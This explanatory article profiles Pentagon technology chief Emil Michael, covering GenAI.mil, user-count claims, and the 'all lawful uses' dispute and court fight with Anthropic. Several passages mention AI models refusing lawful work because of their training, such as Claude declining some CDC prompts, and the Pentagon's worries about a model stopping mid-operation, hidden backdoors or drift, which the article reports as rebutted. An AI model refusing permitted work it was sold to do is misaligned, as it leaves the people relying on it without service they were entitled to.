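# Emil Michael on military use of frontier AI

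## Emil Michael's office and his AI programme at the Pentagon

Emil Michael is the US Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, which makes him the chief technology officer of the Pentagon, or Department of Defense. The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Michael took office in May 2025 after a career in technology companies, most prominently Uber, and has also run the Pentagon's AI work since August 2025. His main AI project has been putting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, into military use. The companies that build these models sell them under usage policies, contract terms that list what a customer may not do with the model. Michael demanded that the companies permit all lawful uses, which led to an open conflict with one of them, Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

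### From Uber to the Pentagon

Michael had already worked at the Pentagon when Donald Trump chose him for the post in December 2024. His family, Christians from Egypt, emigrated to the United States, and he went to public school in New Rochelle, New York. *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that he went on to Harvard and Stanford Law School, worked briefly at Goldman Sachs, and then joined Tellme Networks, a voice-recognition start-up that Microsoft bought in 2007 for roughly $800 million. From 2009 to 2011 he was a White House fellow and special assistant to Robert Gates, then secretary of defense. He joined Uber in 2013 as chief business officer. In his four years there the company raised nearly $15 billion and its valuation reached about $70 billion. From 2014 he also sat on the Defense Business Board, which advises the Pentagon on business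 practice.

In 2014, BuzzFeed reported that Michael had floated spending a million dollars on opposition researchers and journalists to look into the personal lives of reporters covering Uber. That same year, he and other Uber executives visited a hostess karaoke bar in Seoul, and a female manager who was with them later complained to human resources. Michael has apologised for both episodes. He left Uber in 2017, after former attorney general Eric Holder investigated the company's workplace. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026) describes him in those years as an aggressive dealmaker for a start-up that was wrangling with governments.

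### The office and the 2025 hearing

The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned Michael and three other nominees on 27 March 2025. In the committee's official record, *To Consider the Nominations of* (2026), the chairman, Roger Wicker, treats "under secretary for research and engineering" and "chief technology officer" as two names for the same job. The holder decides which technologies the Pentagon develops, while a separate under secretary, for acquisition and sustainment, oversees the buying and upkeep of weapons. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, said the under secretary for research and engineering manages investment in AI, quantum computing, hypersonics (very fast missiles), biotechnology and microelectronics. Reed also listed responsibility for the defence laboratories, the test ranges and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and for getting research across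 what officials call the valley of death, the gap between a promising result and equipment that troops can use.

Michael told the senators that the central element of the work was "innovation at speed". He wanted the Pentagon to take more risks, stop failing projects sooner and, given how quickly China was advancing, factor time into every decision. He also proposed that the Pentagon write more realistic requirements and spare smaller firms some of the paperwork, while companies would carry more of the risk of their own failures. He offered Uber as proof of what speed could do, saying that it had cut drunk-driving deaths by half. In his written statement, he said instead that Uber had cut drunk driving itself by almost half. He gave no source for either claim.

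Reed told Michael that the administration was dismissing technical staff without cause and encouraging others to leave, and that many of them could earn far more elsewhere. Michael replied that laboratories such as DARPA "ought to be fortified" and that engineers stay where their successes are honoured. He did not promise to stop the dismissals, and Reed ended by saying he hoped Michael could reverse the policy. Jeanne Shaheen asked how the nominees reconciled their calls for more resources with a reported plan to cut defence spending by 8 per cent a year. Another nominee disputed the report. Michael said only that a new leader should first check whether the resources fit the mission. When Ted Budd asked about Chinese theft of American technology, Michael said that preventing it would be among his most important tasks.

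He also discussed AI in two other answers. When Angus King asked whether he would keep supporting research in universities, government and industry, Michael said he would. He gave AI as an example, saying that private companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in it, orders of magnitude more than the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon "should be leveraging that in some way". He told Tommy Tuberville much the same, adding that the government should not duplicate what industry already does and should save its own effort for basic research that earns no profit. This is hard to dispute on budgetary grounds, but it means the military depends for its best models on a handful of sellers, each with views about how its product should be used.

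### Fourteen priorities become six

The Pentagon keeps a list of critical technology areas to guide where the armed services concentrate their research. Heidi Shyu, who held Michael's post under the previous administration, expanded the list from eleven areas to fourteen in 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities*. Michael cut it to six on 17 November 2025. Explaining the cut to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026, he said the fourteen areas "really did not prioritize anything" and were a "laundry list" that diluted resources and slowed progress (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

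The six that remain are:

- applied artificial intelligence;
- biomanufacturing, which uses living cells to make materials;
- contested logistics, the supply of forces under attack;
- quantum and battlefield information dominance, broadly the means of keeping navigation and communication working in combat;
- scaled directed energy, chiefly lasers;
- scaled hypersonics.

"Scaled", Michael explained, means cheap and proliferated.

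Space and microelectronics are no longer on the list. Michael told the subcommittee that both remain important and that his office would keep giving them attention and resources. Of the five fields that Reed had named in March 2025 as the core of the job, only microelectronics has no successor among the six. The list is shorter partly because areas were consolidated. The University of Arizona's *War Department refocuses on AI, hypersonics and directed energy* (2025) reports that Michael also spoke of merging overlapping programmes and directing money to fewer goals.

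Biomanufacturing is one of the six areas on the list, but a place there does not guarantee money. Joni Ernst, who chaired the May 2026 hearing, pointed out that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had found that the Pentagon planned to wind down two of its three major biomanufacturing initiatives by 2028. Michael said he took the field very seriously and that a new biotechnology office now had a leader, but he could not say why the Pentagon had made those decisions.

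Applied AI heads the list largely because the president had asked for it. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included directions for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon cited the plan when it announced the six areas, in a statement reproduced in Seapower's *War Department Narrows Technology Development Focus to Half Dozen Areas*. Michael also wrote in an internal memo, quoted by Lazarus, that "in alignment" with the plan the department "must become an 'AI-First' organization". The word "applied" fits McKenzie's (2025) reading of the whole revision, in *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List*, as a wish to deliver usable technology sooner. For AI, the quickest way to do that was to buy models that companies had already built.

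### Two more offices and four contracts

The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which buys and deploys AI across the Pentagon, has reported to Michael since August 2025. He has also gained authority over the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into military use. In his May 2026 testimony, he listed both among six organisations now consolidated under his leadership, along with DARPA, the Office of Strategic Capital, the Strategic Capabilities Office and the Test Resource Management Center. He said the consolidation reduced duplication. The change may be smaller for DARPA than it appears from his list, since Reed had treated its care as part of the under secretary's job before Michael took office. The CDAO and the DIU matter more here because they deal with AI companies, and Michael now directs them as well as setting the research priorities.

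The CDAO announced its best-known AI contracts on 14 July 2025, slightly before that arrangement. They went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, and were worth up to $200 million each. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies were to help develop "agentic AI workflows" for national security missions. An agentic system carries out a series of steps towards a goal, for example by finding files, comparing them and drafting a summary. The Pentagon did not specify the missions, though it had earlier expressed interest in intelligence analysis, campaign planning, logistics and data collection. The four awards together committed the Pentagon to at most $800 million, and possibly much less.

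All four companies got the same contract ceiling, including xAI, even though an update to its chatbot Grok had just caused it to produce a string of racist and antisemitic comments, as Albon notes. Doug Matty, who headed the CDAO at the time, justified the awards by saying that commercial products would get advanced AI into combat, intelligence and office work faster. Michael took charge of the CDAO a month later and inherited the four contracts. He later tried to renegotiate Anthropic's terms, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal systems.

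### GenAI.mil

The most visible product of Michael's programme is GenAI.mil, an internal website through which Pentagon staff use commercial AI models. James Mazol, his deputy, described its predecessors as "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force's research laboratory and other places. Michael said the problem was that staff did not know where to find AI tools or what the rules allowed. "So we just blew through that," he said at the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), a public event on 12 June.

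GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with a single product, Google's Gemini for Government. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that a pop-up message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers at launch, and that some staff suspected a hack. Within about two months, five of the six military branches had made the site their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

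More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors may use it. They can chat with a model, get answers from documents they upload, search the web, and build simple agents without writing code. Most of the published examples are office work. Google Cloud suggests using it for pre-meeting notes, staff award nominations and project checklists, and Michael's first example at the Hudson Institute was a job description. By spring 2026, staff had built more than 100,000 agents.

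Gemini was the only model on the site for almost nine months. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined it on 31 August 2026, ChatGPT after months of security testing. All three now hold Impact Level 5 clearance, which covers sensitive but unclassified government data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Officials had promised in December that Claude would be added too, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. Mazol has said that frontier models will also spread to the secret and top-secret networks, for which the Pentagon signed further agreements in 2026.

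Michael responded to worries about error by saying that there is "risk in everything" and that GenAI.mil has guardrails and written policies. He compared it to a web browser, which employees can also use to do things the department forbids. The comparison works for misuse but less well for mistakes, because a browser fetches pages that somebody else wrote, whereas a language model composes new text that may be fluent and wrong. An employee can follow every policy and still pass on a false statement. Training would help with that. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for it, about one for every thirty users Michael claimed at the time, and others were on a waiting list.

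### What the user numbers measure

The Pentagon's main evidence of success is the number of users. Officials give a baseline of 80,000 generative AI users in the department, which Michael dates to December 2025 and Mazol to the start of Trump's second term. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than a million unique users two months after the platform's launch. Michael gave figures of 1.4 million in May 2026 and 1.5 million in June, and the count was almost 1.7 million at the beginning of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In late September, the Pentagon's top AI officer reported more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

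Some of these figures count everyone who has ever used the tools, even once, and others count daily users. In May Michael told the Senate Armed Services Committee that 1.4 million of the department's three million people "have used" its AI tools. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that in June he described 1.5 million out of three and a half million as "using AI every day". The CDAO again gave a cumulative count for the first six months, writing that over 1.6 million people "have used" GenAI.mil. In September Mazol gave both figures. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes him as saying that 1.7 million had used the site and that about half a million seemed to use AI "pretty much every day". On Mazol's account, Michael's June figure for daily use was about three times too high.

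The volume of use supports the same conclusion. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a post from Michael's own office reporting 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts (single requests to a model). That is about 44 prompts per user in a little over five months, or roughly two a week. Even if only half a million people had written all of them, each would have averaged about one per working day. Averages hide a lot of variation, and use may well have risen over the summer, but these figures are very hard to reconcile with 1.5 million daily users in June.

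The September figure is also puzzling, because two million people cannot have used the site in one week if only 1.7 million had ever used it, and the two statements appeared within about a day of each other. Mazol may have been repeating the July total, and ChatGPT and Grok may have drawn in new people since then. Or the weekly figure may count something else, such as accounts or sessions. Either way, use has grown greatly since December, but the number of people who rely on the site is much less certain than the number who have opened it.

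Neither number measures the quality of the work. In Michael's favourite example, an employee who owes Congress an annual report can load the relevant papers into GenAI.mil and have a draft in five hours instead of 200. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, writes that the Pentagon owes Congress upwards of 1,400 reports a year and that the instruction to staff is "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". If every one of those reports went from 200 hours to five, the saving would be about 273,000 hours a year, the work of some 130 full-time employees. That is worth having but small in a department of three million people, and Michael offered the 200 hours only as an illustration.

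There is a fair case for the practice, since many of these reports are presumably routine and condensing supplied documents is among the things language models do best. Staff can check a draft against the papers that went into it. But some of the 200 hours presumably went on that kind of checking, and on asking colleagues whether the papers were right. Michael did not say how much of either is still done in the five hours. Congress orders the reports so that it can supervise the Pentagon, so a wrong figure in one of them does more harm than a wrong figure in an award nomination. Judging the change would require the error rates of the new and old reports, and the opinion of the committee staff who read them. Michael said that the department makes case studies of how people use the site and shares its findings, but those could show which uses are popular without showing which are reliable.

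Michael said that GenAI.mil was at this stage for "the average employee" and not for the troops of Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Discussing combat separately, he said that people still draw up target lists "independent of AI", but that AI can help choose when to strike by weighing the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. He also hoped that AI would speed up weapons design through simulation. These uses do not depend on how many employees use GenAI.mil, except to the extent that familiarity with simple uses prepares people for harder ones, as Michael expects.

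More users also need more computing power. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the current head of the CDAO, said in September that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". Stanley wants the department to match the size of the model to the task. Michael wants more machines, and the Pentagon has asked Congress for close to $30 billion in fiscal year 2027 for what it calls the AI Arsenal, a programme of supercomputers and other computing infrastructure. Michael argues that commercial data centres cannot meet the need because secret work has to run on systems cut off from outside networks.

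## The dispute over "all lawful uses" of AI models

When Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he read its contracts with AI companies, and Anthropic's appalled him. He told Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication, that he had found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning a strike with bombs or missiles. He blamed Biden administration officials, who he said had been "asleep at the wheel". This is only partly fair, because although defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, the CDAO signed its own agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, when Michael was already under secretary. Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* reports that he later said the Pentagon had signed all four of that summer's agreements "without a lot of specificity".

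### From GenAI.mil to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new use of Claude, on GenAI.mil. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts of the negotiation in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare (broadly, the use of lethal force without human involvement) and mass surveillance of Americans.

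Michael remembers a different order of events. In a podcast interview covered in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said that he first raised military scenarios with Anthropic, which offered an exception for each. By his account, the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" only after he concluded that exceptions would never be enough. Lin places the demand at the start of the GenAI.mil talks. If she is right, it was not a response to how Anthropic bargained.

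Anthropic gave up substantial restrictions for the Pentagon. Its public policy forbids customers to use Claude to design weapons or to track people for "battlefield management applications", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. By January 2026, its policy for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Michael still cites battlefield management as an example of what Anthropic would not allow, although it was not one of the two points that ended the talks.

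Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, made Michael's demand a general rule. In a memo on AI strategy, under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. After that, a special arrangement for Anthropic would have been an exception to Hegseth's policy.

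The emails became public on 30 June 2026 through one of Anthropic's lawsuits. In January, after several weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped "we are closer to engaging with your revised POV" (Dellinger, *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (2026)). Amodei had not revised his position. On 15 January he explained his proposed limits at length, writing that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei objected that "all lawful uses" could not protect Americans from surveillance that the law already allows. On 15 February he told Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic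 and Dario Amodei* (2026)).

Both sides were also arguing in public by then. Amodei had published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Hegseth had said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael came to believe that Anthropic was leaking details of the talks to win over OpenAI's researchers and customers who disliked Trump. Amodei complained to Michael about public statements by "senior administration officials".

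Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that its product endangers national security. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to the country and the other as essential to it.

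Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, though he hoped to keep the Pentagon as a customer. That day he told Michael that the department's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Talks continued into the last afternoon. According to The Atlantic's reporting, excerpted in *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*, the talks failed when Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted Claude to analyse bulk data collected from Americans. Trump and Hegseth then cut the company off, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation.

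Negotiations still continued after that. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and commented, "I think we are very close here". The next day, Amodei wrote publicly of "productive conversations", and Michael then posted that there was no active negotiation, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### The companies that accepted

OpenAI and xAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" by the deadline, according to Fortune (2026). In early March Michael said that Google had also accepted the Pentagon's terms, which left Anthropic the only one of the four companies to refuse. Companies that accepted may still have kept some safeguards. OpenAI reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater".

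More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI sided with Anthropic, signing an open letter that asked their own leaders to take the same position. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned in March, writing that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had "deserved more deliberation than they got". In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, Ma (2026) reports both her resignation and Michael's explanation that he wanted every supplier on "the same exact terms" so that the Pentagon could replace one with another.

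### Michael's case

Michael's first argument is about democracy. He told reporters in February 2026 that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and the Pentagon obeys. In his view, a company that adds its own rules is taking a power nobody elected it to hold, and "that is not democratic". He has also compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that Boeing does not tell the Pentagon where it may fly a plane.

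In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Unlike a law, a usage policy also binds only the customers who sign it. And many of the rules on autonomous weapons that Michael relies on are the Pentagon's own regulations, so the Pentagon partly decides what counts as "lawful" and can change those rules. The aircraft comparison is still better than these replies suggest. A manufacturer may warn that a plane is unsafe above a certain speed, and Anthropic's doubts about autonomous weapons are a warning of that kind. Its objection to surveillance is different because it was refusing a lawful use on principle, which aircraft makers do not normally do after a sale.

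Michael also told Pirate Wires that he could not list in advance every exception that a department of three million people might need, and he said on the podcast that he could not foresee the next 20 years. This practical objection is strong against the contract he says he inherited, which had 25 pages of prohibitions. It is weaker against two prohibitions, because uses outside them need no exception. The July 2025 agreement also ran for only two years, so the parties would have had to revisit its terms long before 20 years were up.

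Michael also fears losing a model in the middle of an operation. He described to an audience of investors an AI agent that suddenly stops working because of safeguards its maker built in, and said, "That's a risk I cannot take." He conflates two ways the Pentagon could lose Claude. A supplier may end a contract, or a model may refuse an instruction because of its training. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. An "all lawful uses" clause would not by itself prevent such refusals, because it does not change the model's training. To guard against them, the Pentagon would have to test the model on military tasks beforehand. To guard against the end of a contract, it would need a notice period or a second supplier. Whether Anthropic could have interfered with a model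 the Pentagon already had became a central question in court.

Michael told DefenseScoop in *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon'* that "We want guardrails", provided that they are "tuned for military applications". He says that the AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in Trump's first term still apply. This is in some tension with Hegseth's heading about utopian idealism, but it narrows the disagreement to whether the Pentagon should choose the safeguards, as Michael wanted.

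### The question to Palantir

Michael traces his fear of a withdrawal to the early January 2026 raid in which American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The military reportedly used Claude in the operation through Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software is one way to access Claude on classified networks. Afterwards, someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid, and a Palantir executive told the Pentagon about the inquiry.

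According to Michael, a senior Anthropic executive was "trying to get classified information" and implied that the company might pull its software, or add a guardrail, if it disliked how the military had used Claude. Michael told Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they saw how much they depended on one supplier.

Anthropic calls this account false. It says the inquiry was routine and that it has raised only "strictly technical matters" with its partners. A spokesman told Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that the company had expressed no concern. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology defended the question even if it was more than routine. She said the technology is new and "fails in unpredictable ways", so its maker should ask what a customer is trying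 to do with it.

Lin found nothing in the court record to show whether the executive's question concerned Claude's abilities, the morality or legality of the raid, or something else. She found it undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that operation. Michael identified no step that Anthropic had taken to stop it. His account of the implied threat also came to him through Palantir, so it may rest on a misunderstanding. The worry about depending on one supplier was reasonable whatever the executive meant, but the raid cannot explain the demand for "all lawful uses", because the Pentagon had made that demand the previous autumn.

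### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomy because the models were not reliable enough, and Amodei did not present the objection as permanent. He called partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy" and wrote that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. But in February 2026 he considered frontier models "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without a person, and he said he would not knowingly sell a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He says he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but it did not accept.

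One reply is that the Pentagon can judge the model's reliability for itself. It tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and it knows far more than Anthropic about weapons. Amodei's public statement gave no error rates that would let an outsider judge. But Anthropic trained the model and has seen it fail in ways that a buyer's tests may miss. When a weapon has no person in control, nobody can catch its mistakes the way a colleague can catch one in a GenAI.mil report. That is a good reason for caution about fielding such weapons, though it does not by itself show that the supplier should have the final say.

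Amodei argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and the work of combining them has limited what officials could learn. AI removes most of that work, so an agency could assemble "a comprehensive picture of any person's life" automatically and for very large numbers of people. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, because buying the records is legal. Anthropic also warned that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

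Amodei said that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, calling the choice of contractors "the Department's prerogative". He promised to help with a handover and to keep Claude available, on the terms he had proposed, for as long as the department needed it. The District Court agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked. In practice that freedom was limited at first, since Claude had until recently been the only frontier model cleared for classified work. By September, Michael was saying that 90 per cent of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). So Anthropic's terms could not have bound the military for long, but for much of 2026 refusing them outright would have had real drawbacks.

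### Missiles, lasers and bulk data

In Michael's favourite example, the United States has 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound. (He said two minutes in a later interview, transcribed in CDR Salamander (2026), *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*.) AI would have to tell the missile from its decoys and choose a weapon faster than a person could. He ties the example to Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, which would place some interceptors in space.

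Whether a ban on lethal autonomous warfare covers this case depends on its wording. Destroying an unmanned missile in space kills nobody, so the ban would not apply in the ordinary sense of "lethal". But in his public statement, Amodei referred to "fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as those that "automate selecting and engaging targets" with no human in the loop. An automatic interceptor fits that definition, so a careful contract would need an explicit exception. Anthropic says it offered one. Its spokesman told Albergotti that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" allowed missile defence.

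Michael says the exception came with an impossible condition. In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 to call them "in real time" for authorisation. Anthropic calls the claim that Amodei suggested this "patently false", and Michael replies that 20 people in the room could confirm it. If the contract had required a call, he would be right to reject it, since nobody can negotiate a waiver in 90 seconds. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Someone at the meeting may have made a careless remark that never entered a draft of the contract. That would explain why both sides are so sure, but the remark would then not have been an obstacle to signing.

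The laser is an easier case, in which an AI system shoots down a swarm of drones attacking a base at night while the soldiers are asleep. The targets are again machines, and even Michael says that Anthropic was willing to make an exception. The laser could still hit an aircraft with people in it, which is a reason to test the system and restrict where it may fire. Michael similarly says that the Pentagon is developing procedures that allow more autonomy where the risk is lower. He calls interception in space low-risk because the system is only trying to hit "something that's trying to get you".

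Both examples are defensive, yet Michael told Amodei by email that there is "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. He has a point, because an interceptor that can destroy a missile may also be able to destroy a crewed aircraft. But the same point limits what his examples prove. They show that a ban needs exceptions for defence against machines, which Anthropic accepted, but not that a language model should choose human targets. The greater autonomy that the military wants for swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles is the harder case, and he mentions it less often.

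Anthropic offered no exception for one example, the bulk collection of public information. Michael complained that the company would not let the Pentagon use its model to "bulk-collect public information on people". He found this hypocritical because AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet to train their models. The comparison has some force as a complaint about privacy, but Amodei was concerned about what a government could do with a profile of each citizen, and Anthropic cannot arrest people or put them under investigation. Michael also says that domestic surveillance is "not our business", because the Pentagon is not the FBI. If so, a ban would have made little difference to the Pentagon unless it also blocked legitimate work. It might have, since an analyst studying a foreign network could easily collect Americans' data incidentally, and a contract would have to define when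 that becomes mass surveillance.

### Where the two sides part

Michael and Anthropic were closer on autonomous weapons than their public quarrel suggested. Michael wanted a partner who would "work with me on autonomous, because someday it'll be real", and Amodei had offered joint research towards the same end. They disagreed about who decides when a model is ready to kill without a person's approval. Michael thinks the Pentagon should decide, under its own tests and regulations, while Anthropic wanted to withhold Claude until it also judged the model ready. Agreed tests might have brought them closer, and Anthropic's objection should weaken as models become more reliable.

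More capable models make the surveillance problem worse because they can build more accurate profiles of more people. Michael holds that a supplier should not forbid what Congress has allowed. Anthropic holds that Congress never considered what AI can now do with purchased data, and that a company may refuse to supply AI for this use until Congress does. Albergotti cites an argument from Lawfare, a legal publication, that Congress should set these rules instead of leaving them to "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO". Without a statute on purchased data, the limit depends on the terms each supplier will accept. Such a statute would meet Michael's demand for democratic rules and could answer Amodei's complaint that the current ones are outdated.

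## Michael's supply-chain-risk memo and how two courts judged it

After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could have ended its contract and bought elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. Trump and Hegseth went further. On the afternoon of Friday 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain-risk designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Michael's memo justifying the designation is dated the following Monday, 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

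### Two laws and two definitions of risk

Hegseth acted under two laws. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Each lets the secretary exclude a supplier from certain contracts and subcontracts if he first finds in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Their definitions of a supply-chain risk are similar but differ in a few important words.

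| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
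| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute | Required, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

Anthropic is an American company that announced its restrictions openly, so to call it an adversary, the Pentagon had to make claims about its intentions. Michael tries to do so in much of his memo.

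### The memo and the record

The four-page memo contains the government's entire rationale for the section 3252 designation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that a memorandum by Michael also supplied most of the Pentagon's reasons in the appeals case. Michael wrote that Anthropic had begun as a "potentially manageable" negotiating problem and become "an unacceptable national security threat" during the talks.

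Michael first argued that by refusing to allow all lawful uses, Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto", which met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon is only a promise in a contract. The company cannot enforce it through the software or see what the military asks Claude to do. It might sue over a breach or end the contract, but it could not block an operation. The restrictions were already in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon identified no supply-chain risk until the week of the designation. The restrictions may have come to matter more as the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons advanced, but the Pentagon could change suppliers for that reason without a finding of sabotage.

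Michael also made a more alarming technical claim, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. For models already in use, the evidence contradicts all of this, and the government did not rebut it. Once Anthropic hands a model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The model is static, so it cannot drift. Claude Gov, the version made for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

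In a court declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. He dropped that claim in his next declaration, on 24 March, and wrote only about the risk in updates. The government's lawyers later told Judge Lin that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

Their remaining concern was the next version of Claude. Michael's argument is better here, because Anthropic does decide how each new model will behave. In a March 2026 interview, he argued that Claude's constitution, a statement of principles that Anthropic uses in training, builds the company's policy preferences into the model. By July, Lawfare reported, the government was arguing in court that undisclosed guardrails reflecting Anthropic's "private view of morality" could endanger troops and civilians. Anthropic's leaders describe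 the training in similar terms, though with approval. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that the training makes Claude follow "a set of normative principles", including respect for privacy and political freedom. A model trained to follow those principles could refuse to help with lawful surveillance.

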